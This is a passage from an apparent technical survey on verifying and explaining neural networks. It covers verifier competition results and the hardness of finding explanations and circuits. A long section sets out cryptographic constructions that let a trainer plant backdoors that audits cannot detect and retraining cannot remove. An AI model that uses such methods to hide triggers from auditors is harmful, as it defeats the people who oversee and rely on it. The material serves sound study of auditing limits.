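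The theorem does apply to the programs that a model writes, if the programming language is general enough. It also applies to an idealised agent that can run for any number of steps and store unlimited data, because a network can then control a computation of any length. But it rules out only a method that works for every program. Someone can still prove a particular program safe, or require a model to write only programs that come with a proof.

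### What verifiers solve in practice

Developers of verification programs compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 programs. The main track had 3,373 problems on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them within the time limits, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Nearly a third of the problems came from one benchmark with very small networks, and α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the rest.

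The best verifiers calculate a range for every unit, layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x − y), where x lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.2. Then x − y lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so the unit is on for every allowed input, and the verifier can skip the case where it is off. If the range includes both positive and negative numbers, the verifier uses a looser bound that covers both cases. If the final bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem into smaller ones and calculates again. In the worst case the number of splits grows exponentially, but when the set of allowed inputs is small, often only a few units could be either on or off.

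Verification can be much easier in practice than in the worst case, as it is for ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units, so the general bound on the number of regions is about 10⁵¹. But three programs solved all 186 verification problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
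|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| SAT ReLU | 100 to 35,000 | A 3-SAT formula written as a network has no satisfying assignment | 100 of 100 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changing some or all pixels slightly does not change the label | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to an image do not change the label | 160 of 200 |
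| Traffic-sign classifiers, mostly with one-bit weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | The same | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The same | 123 of 200 |

The SAT ReLU benchmark uses essentially the reduction described above, and four programs solved every instance. This is consistent with the theorem because the formulas are random and have at most 100 variables, a size that modern satisfiability programs handle easily.

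The number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, and a typical one has about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16, yet the winner failed on more than a third of their problems. The benchmark's designers, who also develop α,β-CROWN, had removed the easiest problems. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere. This benchmark is also poorly suited to exposing false proofs, because its designers removed most problems with known counterexamples.

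Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. The winner gave one and the program in fourth place gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had Claude Code write it over two months. Because verifiers can make such errors, a proof of safety depends on the verifier being free of bugs. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

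Verification can find failures that ordinary testing misses. The benchmark SoundnessBench contains counterexamples placed where the usual search methods rarely find them. The winning verifier found 45 of them, while a simple program that used only a standard gradient-based attack found none. However, the benchmark's networks have at most 1.7 million parameters, and the verifier is given the set of forbidden outputs.

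### The distance to language models

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 200 times as many parameters as VGG-16. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) applied verification to individual layers of GPT-2 and other small language models, but state that current verifiers cannot handle a full model. They hope to combine proofs about separate layers into one. This requires each layer's proof to cover every output the previous layer can produce. In their test on the sixth layer of GPT-2, the set of inputs covered was about five times too small.

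The proofs that succeed for image classifiers also cover only inputs close to particular images, whereas a developer of a language model would want a proof that covers every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to try them all, since any one of them might violate the property. A verifier that reads the weights can avoid this only if it can reason about many prompts at once, which requires a compact description of the set.

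### Writing the property down

Even a perfect verifier would need someone to state the property mathematically. For ACAS Xu, an engineer can describe a flight situation with ranges for five numbers and require that the network never give certain advice there, but nobody has a mathematical definition of "harmful".

The safeNLP benchmark tests small networks that sort sentences into two classes, for example to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Each problem starts with a sentence that people have labelled and a set of generated rewordings with the same meaning, each turned into a list of 30 numbers. The smallest box around these points stands in for all sentences with that meaning, and the problem is to determine whether the network gives every point in the box the right label. Two programs solved all 1,080 problems, proving the property for 418 boxes and finding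 a counterexample in the other 662.

The box only approximates "sentences with this meaning". Some rewordings that nobody generated may lie outside it, so a proof does not cover them. Many points inside it do not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be an input that no user could type.

A second network can also define the property. One of the competition's benchmarks does this for a network that generates pictures of a car at a requested distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. A developer could similarly try to prove that a language model never produces text that a harm classifier would flag. The proof would cover every allowed prompt, but it would not rule out harmful text that the classifier fails to flag.

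## The hardness of explaining neural networks

A verifier can determine whether a network has a property that someone has already specified. People often also want to know why the network gave a particular output. A rejected loan applicant may ask which facts in the application led to the rejection, and a researcher may ask which neurons did. Complexity theorists have defined several versions of this question mathematically.

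### Questions about a single decision

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study models that take n yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no output. They ask three main questions about a model and an input:

- **Smallest change:** can changing at most k features flip the output?
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** is there a set of at most k features whose current values fix the output, whatever the other features are?
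- **Counting completions:** if some features keep their values and the others vary freely, how many of the resulting inputs get a "yes"?

Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has no recent default and has either a steady income or a guarantor. One applicant meets all three conditions and gets the loan. The smallest change that would reverse this decision is to one feature, because a recent default alone would be enough.

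No single feature is a sufficient reason. An applicant with no default is refused if they have neither income nor a guarantor, and an applicant with a default is always refused, even with both. "No default" and "steady income" together guarantee approval with or without a guarantor, so the smallest sufficient reason has two features. "No default" and "guarantor" is another of the same size. For the count, if "no default" is fixed and the other two features vary, three of the four possible applicants get the loan.

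Trying every set of features on every possible applicant is easy with three features but hopeless with 300.

### How the answers depend on the type of model

Barceló and colleagues compare ReLU networks with two simpler kinds of model. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. A decision diagram tests one feature at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a classification. Decision trees are a special case of decision diagrams.

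| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is a given set of features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| Counting completions | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

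Deciding whether a change of at most a given size would alter the network's output is in NP, because the altered input serves as the certificate and running the network on it is fast. Checking that a set of features is a sufficient reason means showing that the output stays the same for every possible setting of the other features, which is a verification problem. Deciding whether a sufficient reason of a given size exists therefore has the form "is there a set such that for all completions", which puts it one level above NP.

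Linear models don't have this problem because each feature contributes the same amount whatever the others are. The loan model is linear, with two points for no default, one for steady income and one for a guarantor, and it approves at three points. To find the smallest sufficient reason, we add the applicant's features from most points to fewest until they total three, which guarantees approval even if all the others are missing. Here, no default and steady income are enough. In a neural network, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so no fixed ranking works.

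The table only partly supports the usual ranking of models by interpretability. Neural networks are never easier to explain than decision trees or linear models, but decision trees are harder than linear models for one question and easier for another. Counting for linear models is also easier than it looks from the table, because an efficient algorithm can approximate the count as closely as desired. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for networks.

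Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have defined what makes a model understandable to people. A computer can quickly find a smallest sufficient reason for a linear model's decision, but if the model has 10,000 features, that reason may contain thousands of them.

The problems are hard even for networks with only a few layers. However, Barceló and colleagues used a finer classification of hardness to show that, if the weights have few digits, the smallest change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. This result depends on an unproven assumption about the classification.

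### Probable reasons and importance scores

A sufficient reason must guarantee the output however the other features are set, so it may have to include nearly all the features. The requirement can be loosened so that the output only has to stay the same with a probability of at least, say, 95% when the other features are random. This can allow smaller reasons, but it can also make them harder to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Arenas and colleagues about decision trees. For a tree, an efficient algorithm can find an ordinary sufficient reason with no unnecessary features, but the same task with a probability threshold is NP-hard.

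Fixing another feature can lower the probability that the model makes the same decision. Suppose a model approves anyone with an income or a guarantor, and an applicant has only a guarantor. If nothing is fixed, three quarters of random applicants get the loan. If we fix "no income", only half do. A search that drops one feature at a time can therefore stop at a larger set of fixed features than necessary, because dropping any one feature fails but dropping several together would work.

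Averaging over all inputs removes this problem. Two random applicants get the same decision from the simpler model 62.5% of the time, and 75% of the time if they match on income. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that matching on more features never lowers such an average, so dropping one feature at a time works. If the average runs over a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. For a single decision by a neural network, the same task is NP-hard, and unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a reason within any bounded factor of the smallest size. The tractable version identifies features that matter across the dataset, which may not help an applicant who wants to know why they were refused.

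Shapley scores, a popular alternative, give each feature a number. We compute them for the first loan model by revealing the applicant's features in random order and tracking the probability of approval, which rises from 3/8 to 1. A feature's score is the average change in this probability when the feature is revealed, taken over all orders. "No default" scores 11/24, and income and guarantor score 1/12 each.

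Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) report in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that, if features are independent, computing Shapley scores takes polynomial time for one decision tree but is #P-complete for a linear model. Neural networks include linear models as a special case, so computing the scores for them is at least as hard. Explaining a combination of a few trees remains tractable, but every kind of explanation they studied is intractable for a combination of even two linear models. The #P-completeness result is for exact scores, but 10,000 random samples are enough to estimate a Shapley score to within about 0.02 when features are independent.

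### Restricting explanations to realistic inputs

Some completions never occur in practice. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) gives the example of a decision tree that tells images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. A few pixels might settle the answer for every handwritten digit, yet fail as a sufficient reason because filling in the other pixels with part of a cat picture changes the output. Developers can train a second model to detect realistic inputs and then ignore all the others.

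Amir and colleagues proved that explaining a model this way is generally at least as hard as explaining the detector. Suppose we want to explain why a network g outputs "yes" on an input x. We build a trivial classifier that outputs "yes" on x and "no" on everything else, and a detector that accepts x and every input on which g outputs "no". A set of features is then a sufficient reason for the trivial classifier's output on x, among accepted inputs, exactly when it is a sufficient reason for g's output on x. In both cases, the condition is that no way of filling in the other features makes g output "no".

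Recognising realistic images is usually harder than telling a 0 from a 1, so the detector will often be a neural network even if the classifier is a tree. In that case, finding the smallest change is NP-complete instead of solvable in polynomial time, and finding the smallest sufficient reason moves up to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Difficulty arises even with two linear models. The classifier can test whether a weighted sum is at least T, and the detector can test whether it is at most T. An input passes both tests only if the sum is exactly T, and choosing numbers from a given list that add up to an exact total is a standard NP-complete problem.

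These are again worst-case results, and Amir and colleagues suggest that cruder descriptions of the realistic inputs might be easier to work with. For example, if the description is a list of 10,000 records, checking a proposed reason takes at most 10,000 runs of the model.

### Finding model circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network by its internal parts. They often look for a model circuit, a small part of the network that produces a given behaviour. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies the complexity of many versions of this search for multilayer networks, treating each neuron as a separate part.

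| What the researcher wants | For one known input | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| At most k neurons that give the network's output on their own | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |
| At most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that carry over the output for another input when their values are copied from it | NP-complete | NP-hard |
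| At most k neurons that include one from every circuit sufficient for the behaviour | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Proof that removing any k neurons from a given set leaves the output unchanged | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| The number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Neurons that are active on one list of inputs and not on another | Polynomial time | Open |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be essential | Polynomial time | Open |

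The first row has the same structure as sufficient reasons. Testing a proposed circuit on one input takes a single run, but testing it on every input is a verification problem.

A problem that is hard in general may be manageable when some quantity k is small. It is called fixed-parameter tractable if the exponential part of the running time depends only on k, as in 2ᵏ × n. Adolfi and colleagues found evidence that most of these searches are not fixed-parameter tractable, even when the depth, the number of outputs, the largest weight and the size of the requested circuit are all small. Testing whether an output survives removals from a given set of neurons is an exception. If the set has 20 neurons, about a million runs cover every combination.

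Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't help much either. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm for the first four rows can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or bring the ratio of their sizes arbitrarily close to 1. The same limits apply to randomised algorithms that are allowed an occasional failure.

A simple algorithm finds what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, the last row of the table. We list the neurons in some order and remove the first half. If the output stays the same, we remove more, and if it changes, we put some back. With a million neurons, this binary search takes about 20 tests to find a point in the list where removing all the earlier neurons preserves the output but removing the next one as well changes it. The neurons from that point on form a sufficient circuit, and the first of them is essential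 to it. The rest may be unnecessary. If the essential neuron is first in the list, the circuit is the whole network.

Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of practical methods. One widely used algorithm, by Conmy and colleagues, removes a component whenever doing so has little effect on the network's behaviour. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find the smallest ones. A circuit that matches the network on test inputs may fail on others. The results also vary with the test inputs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits that a common method found.

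Adolfi and colleagues write that the hardness results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. Searches that concern a single input are mostly in NP, so researchers could translate them into satisfiability problems and use existing solvers, which often do well in practice. Researchers do not yet know whether an efficient algorithm can find, for a single input, a circuit of any size with no unnecessary neurons.

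### Model circuits with proofs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition described in the previous section, to find circuits that provably match the full network on more than a sample of inputs. They start with the whole network and try to remove one component at a time. For each removal, they give the verifier the full network and a copy that contains only the remaining circuit, both connected to the same input. They remove the component if the verifier proves that the two outputs stay within a set tolerance for every input in a small region around each of three images.

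They compared this with a method that checks each removal only on the three images themselves. The table gives average circuit sizes, and its fourth column shows how many of the simpler method's circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout the regions.

| Task | Components in the network | Circuit size when checked on samples | Share of these circuits that held throughout | Circuit size with proof | Average time with proof |
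|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The simpler method took less than a second on average. Three images is a small sample, so checking more might have closed part of the gap. The proved circuits are only slightly larger, but they still make up a large share of these tiny networks. The digit circuit contains about half the neurons, and the aircraft circuit contains nearly seven of the eight filters.

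In these experiments, removed components output zero, a value they may never take in the intact network. In a second set of experiments, the verifier had to allow for every combination of values that the removed components could have for inputs in the region. The proved circuits were again about the same size as those from sampling, and finding them took between three and 90 minutes.

It is also hard to say when a circuit has no unnecessary parts. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network whose components include one that outputs the bit x₂ and two that output x₁. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of its components output 1, and its output always equals x₂. These three components form a correct circuit because the two copies of x₁ cancel out. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, so a search that tests only single removals would keep them all. But removing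 both copies of x₁ leaves a correct circuit with one component.

The search avoids this trap if adding components to a correct circuit never makes it incorrect. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the regions, this holds when a circuit must pass both kinds of test described above. Common informal tests don't guarantee this. Niels and Iván show in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can pass widely used tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality and still contain a smaller circuit that also passes them.

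Under the same conditions, one can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. If removing a group of components from the full network breaks the behaviour, every correct circuit must contain at least one of them. A solver can find the smallest set with at least one component from each known group, and no correct circuit can be smaller than this set. On the digit network, some of the circuits Hadad and colleagues found were exactly this size.

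The method only works on networks that a verifier can handle, which excludes large language models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that most current methods for explaining language models find the circuit behind a single token, and that behaviour that develops over many tokens remains hard to explain.

### Useful explanations and smallest explanations

One can object that hardly anyone needs the smallest explanation. A loan applicant can use any short, true reason, and an engineer can use any circuit that correctly predicts the effect of an edit. Many of the hardness results are about finding an explanation of minimum size, so they may have little bearing on how hard it is to find a good one.

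Finding an explanation is easier if it doesn't have to be the smallest one, but we still have to check that it is true. To shorten a sufficient reason with 300 features, we can try removing each feature once, leaving it out if the remaining set is still sufficient. This takes 300 checks instead of a search through 2³⁰⁰ sets, but for a neural network each check is coNP-complete. The approach is therefore practical where verifiers work well. Elsewhere, researchers have to test explanations on samples, and in Hadad and colleagues' experiments, most circuits tested that way failed on slightly altered images.

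How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who uses a circuit to fix a bug will notice if the fix fails and can look for another circuit. But a circuit that matches a model on every tested prompt is weak evidence that the model will not behave harmfully on other prompts, especially if someone has chosen those prompts, or altered the model, to avoid detection.

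## Backdoors that cannot be detected in a trained model

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that affects its behaviour only when an input contains a particular trigger. Anyone who trains a model for others could plant one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can do this so that no efficient test reveals the backdoor.

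In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it has withheld from the company, so the company can't easily lie about that. But such tests cover mostly ordinary applications. The company could build the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as different final digits in the requested amount, guarantees approval. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

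### What undetectable means

The definition compares an honest training algorithm with a dishonest one that returns a classifier together with a secret key. Anyone with the key can turn any input x into a nearby input x′ that the classifier puts in a different class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the dishonest algorithm's classifiers from the honest algorithm's with more than a negligible advantage.

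A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one using queries alone. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can do so even by reading every weight. In both cases, the backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as the honest one, because a test can measure accuracy. Inputs that trigger the backdoor by accident must also be extremely rare.

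### Backdoors from digital signatures

The black-box theorem covers every classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and another part as a digital signature, and checks the signature with a public key. It gives the original model's answer unless the signature is valid, in which case the check overrides that answer. The company holds the secret key, so it can sign any application by altering a few unimportant digits.

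To find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, the bank would have to forge a signature. Reading the weights doesn't help, because they contain only the public key. Random testing doesn't help either. If one in 2¹²⁸ possible signatures is valid, randomly trying a billion per second since the Big Bang would have had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding one.

Signature schemes stay secure even after an attacker has seen many signed messages, so an applicant who has bought several altered applications still can't produce a new one. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

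The construction is not white-box undetectable, because an auditor who reads the weights may recognise the signature check, even though they can't trigger the backdoor. As of 2022, it was an open question whether a backdoor for a natural training method can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

The bank might retrain the model a little to disrupt any backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely, because any network has an equivalent of similar size, one layer deeper, that gradient descent never changes. Such a network can compute its output three times and take the median. A small change to one weight then affects only one of the three copies, so the median stays the same and every gradient is zero. A network that never changes during training would look suspicious, but the theorem means that a few rounds of retraining are not guaranteed to remove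 a backdoor.

### Backdoors hidden in the random numbers

The white-box theorems concern a method called learning with random features. The first layer's weights are random numbers that training never changes, and training only decides how to weight the resulting features. In one version, each feature is

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where x is the input, g is a list of normally distributed random weights and b is a random shift. The classifier reports whether the weighted sum of the features is positive or negative.

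The dishonest trainer runs this algorithm on the correct data but draws the lists g from a different distribution. Each list looks like ordinary random numbers, but for a secret vector k, g·k is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, which reverses its sign, so the classification flips regardless of the weights chosen in training. For example, weighted features of 0.8, −0.3 and 0.4, which sum to 0.9, become about −0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, which sum to −0.9.

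Telling such lists from ordinary random ones is called the continuous learning with errors problem. An efficient method for solving it would also find unusually short vectors in any lattice. If no efficient method can do that, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with access to all the weights, the training data and the random numbers.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, where the key changes only a few input features. Adding the key to an input increases the spread of the values that reach the ReLU units, which lets the trainer raise the output. This backdoor is undetectable if the planted clique problem, which is to find a large group of nodes that are all connected to each other and hidden in a random graph, is hard on average.

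A bank could demand proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The company could honestly supply this proof, because it tampered only with the random numbers. To prevent such tampering, the bank would also have to provide those numbers itself or generate them jointly with the company. This is possible if the bank needs the company only for computing power, but much harder if it relies on the company to choose the training method.

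The hardness results for verification and explanation concern networks built to encode a difficult formula. The white-box backdoor theorems, by contrast, concern typical outputs of a training algorithm that people have used, so they are average-case results. That algorithm is unusual, however, because it leaves the first layer untrained. Goldwasser and colleagues did not establish whether such a backdoor would survive if gradient descent changed every layer, as it does in the language models that auditors examine.

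The cosine backdoor also has two weaknesses. The first customer could easily copy and resell it, because subtracting the original application from the altered one reveals k. It also gives the trainer no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently alter inputs to even greater effect. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. In that paper's terms, the backdoor's strength is below one.

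### Certifying robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. A classifier is robust if it has none. Suppose a training algorithm always produces robust classifiers, and a white-box undetectable backdoor exists for it. Suppose an efficient program certifies classifiers as robust and never certifies one that isn't. The program must reject every backdoored classifier, because the backdoor creates adversarial examples. Since it can't distinguish backdoored classifiers from honestly trained ones, it must also reject nearly all the honestly trained ones, although they are robust.

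This result is consistent with the success of the verification programs described earlier. Their running time can grow exponentially, so they are not efficient in the theorem's sense, but they can still finish on small networks.

The argument also needs a robust training algorithm, and random cosine features do not seem to qualify. If anyone can attack the backdoored networks without the key, the same attack must work on honestly trained networks, because otherwise it would reveal which networks have the backdoor. The honestly trained networks would then have no robustness to certify. The signature construction does apply to robust algorithms, but it defeats only certifiers that query the model or search for adversarial examples. A certifier could still reject any model whose weights contain a signature check.

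### Networks that contain obfuscated programs

Program obfuscation can hide such a check, but its standard guarantee is not enough by itself. The guarantee covers only pairs of programs that compute the same function, and a backdoored model computes a different function from the original.

A pseudorandom generator can hide a backdoor in an obfuscated model. The trainer adds a test that checks whether part of the input is a seed that the generator would stretch into a certain fixed string. If the string is truly random, almost certainly no seed produces it, in which case the test never succeeds and the model computes the same function as one without the test. Obfuscation makes these two models indistinguishable. If the trainer instead produces the string from a secret seed, that seed activates the backdoor. No efficient observer can tell a pseudorandom string from a random one, so the backdoored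 model is also indistinguishable from the model without the test.

In 2024 Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues used obfuscation to extend white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that obfuscation is far too slow for practical use, and that even the honestly trained models must contain obfuscated Boolean circuits in neural-network form. Ordinary networks contain no such circuits, so a backdoored network would stand out among them. The theorem therefore applies only where developers routinely obfuscate their models.

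### Deep networks with a random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues avoid obfuscation and still cover networks with many layers. They impose three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a random matrix to produce m numbers, with m much smaller than n. The matrix entries are independent and normally distributed, and training never changes them.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances by much. The distortion β is the ratio between the most and the least they can stretch a distance.
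- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Each of these has precedents. Random matrices that compress data roughly preserve the distances between data points, and some developers make networks more robust by limiting how much layers can stretch distances. But the second constraint rules out ordinary classifiers, because a final layer that reduces hundreds of numbers to ten scores can map very different inputs to the same output.

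This backdoor gives the trainer a change to the input that has almost no effect on the output, whereas the 2022 backdoors used a small change that had a large effect. The key z is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and adding z to any input leaves the output almost the same. In an image, adding z changes every pixel by one level, which is invisible, but the trainer can add 50 times the key. That visibly alters the image and moves the output at most about 50 times as far, which can still be a tiny distance. A trainer could use such pairs of visibly different images with nearly the same output to make a sensitive system miss something or raise a false alarm.

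Backdoor strength measures the trainer's advantage over everyone else. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find two different inputs whose outputs are closer than some minimum distance. The strength is that distance divided by the largest change in output that adding the key to an input can cause. A backdoor is useful only if its strength is above one.

The main theorem makes two statements about every efficient training algorithm that meets the constraints. First, a dishonest version exists whose models, including all their weights, are within a distance of about √(m/n) of the honest ones. Distance here means the largest difference that any test can show between its rates of positive results on the two kinds of model, even with unlimited computing power. Second, if worst-case lattice problems are hard, the strength of the backdoor is at least about

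2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)).

#### Why the theorem holds

The exponential term comes from a counting argument. For a given z, the first layer produces m numbers. Each is a sum of n random terms, and the sum typically has size about √n. For small κ, the chance that one of these sums has size below κ√n is roughly κ, so the chance that all m sums are this small is roughly κᵐ. There are 2ⁿ possible lists z, so at least one should make all m sums this small if κ is at least about 2^(−n/m).

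An honestly drawn random matrix already maps some vectors nearly to zero, but nobody knows how to find them. The dishonest trainer chooses a vector z first, then draws a random matrix that maps z nearly to zero. This slightly favours matrices that map many such vectors nearly to zero. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number of these vectors varies little from one matrix to another when m is much smaller than n, so the honest and dishonest distributions are close.

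The later layers cannot stretch distances much, so two inputs that the first layer maps close together have similar outputs. These layers also cannot shrink distances much, so if two inputs have nearly the same output, the first layer must map their difference close to zero. An efficient method for finding such pairs would solve hard lattice problems.

#### An illustration with numbers

If n = 10,000 and m = 100, then √(m/n) is 0.1. When an auditor is equally likely to receive an honest or a backdoored model, a distance of 0.1 means the auditor can guess correctly which one it is at most 55% of the time. The full bound also includes a logarithmic factor, which roughly doubles the distance here, and an unspecified constant.

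To calculate the guaranteed strength, we divide 2^(n/m) = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, by √(nm) = 1,000, which leaves 10²⁷. Distortion can greatly reduce this. Leaky ReLU units multiply negative numbers by a small factor, commonly 0.01, instead of setting them to zero, which lowers the guarantee by a factor of 100 per layer. With ten layers and no other distortion, the guaranteed strength is about ten million, again ignoring constants. With 14 layers it is below one, although the true strength may be higher.

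Honest and backdoored models are not perfectly indistinguishable, and Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that comes close to the limit on detection. The test sums the squares of all the entries in the first-layer matrix. This sum averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one. Random variation of about 1,400 in either case hides the difference in a single model, but an auditor with 1,000 models from the same trainer, each with its own backdoor, would have a good chance of noticing it.

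#### Experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a small network on pictures of clothing. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which a simple classifier uses to label it. The classifier reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so a network can meet the constraints and still be useful. The backdoor worked, but the theorem guarantees almost nothing for a network of this size. With 784 pixels and 256 first-layer outputs, √(m/n) is already 0.57, and the guaranteed strength is below one.

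In a separate experiment on matrices with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, the key produced outputs hundreds of millions of times smaller than the smallest that three search methods found. These keys were much stronger than the theorem allows, so a test with unlimited computing power could probably detect them. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests might still fail to detect them, but have not proved it.

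Other work from 2026 extends such ideas to standard image classifiers, with weaker guarantees of undetectability.

### Proving who trained a model

The same theorem has a benign use, which is to let trainers prove that a model is theirs. A trainer who has planted a key z can later reveal it, and anyone can check the claim by running the model on z and on an input of all zeros to see whether the outputs nearly match. Nobody else can efficiently produce a key that passes, even with all the weights, and the model behaves like an honestly trained one.

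Once z is public, others can present it as their own. To avoid this, the trainer can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the checker that the trainer knows a suitable z without revealing it. Such proofs are often too slow for practical use, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect this one to be manageable because the check is simple.

### How the assumptions stand in late 2026

The constructions rest on different assumptions.

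| Construction | Networks covered | What the auditor may use | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures (2022) | Any classifier | Queries | One-way functions exist |
| Random cosine features (2022) | One hidden layer, with a random first layer | All weights | Worst-case lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU features (2022) | One hidden layer, with a random first layer | All weights | Planted clique is hard on average |
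| Obfuscation (2024) | Networks that contain obfuscated circuits | All weights | Secure obfuscation is possible |
| Random compressing matrix (2026) | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | All weights and unlimited computing power | None for undetectability; hard worst-case lattice problems for strength |

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic scheme and were not expected to. Later that month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers had used one of the company's models to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and to find a new attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. The signature backdoor works with any secure signature scheme, so it doesn't depend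 on HAWK.

Anthropic's results of November 2026 concern lattices directly. The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, whose regular algebraic pattern makes cryptography more efficient. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is only slightly slower than polynomial time. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports the company's view that there is no real-world risk to today's security. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, reached a similar conclusion about the current US standards. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack needs vastly more computation against those standards than earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. The panel expects the attack to improve.

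The backdoor theorems rely on general lattices, which have no such structure. Anthropic told the panel that it had found no better attack on mainstream cryptosystems based on unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer. Some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for these systems, and CIRG regards this as meaningful evidence that they are secure. The assumption behind the cosine backdoor and the 2026 construction therefore has, if anything, more support than before.

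None of these theorems assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so its refutation has little effect on them. Guan and colleagues cite a faster attack on elliptic curves that builds on the refutation, but it matters only to a trainer who used elliptic-curve signatures. That trainer would have less security than expected but could switch to another scheme.

If someone found an efficient algorithm for worst-case lattice problems, the proof that the cosine backdoor is undetectable would no longer apply. The 2026 backdoor would remain just as hard to detect, because the bound on the distance between honest and backdoored models is a result in probability that does not depend on lattice problems being hard. But the trainer would lose their proven advantage, since other people might then be able to find similar vectors in both honest and backdoored models. Users who cannot detect a backdoor may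 still be able to disarm it, for example by processing each input before it reaches the model.

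## Screening inputs one at a time

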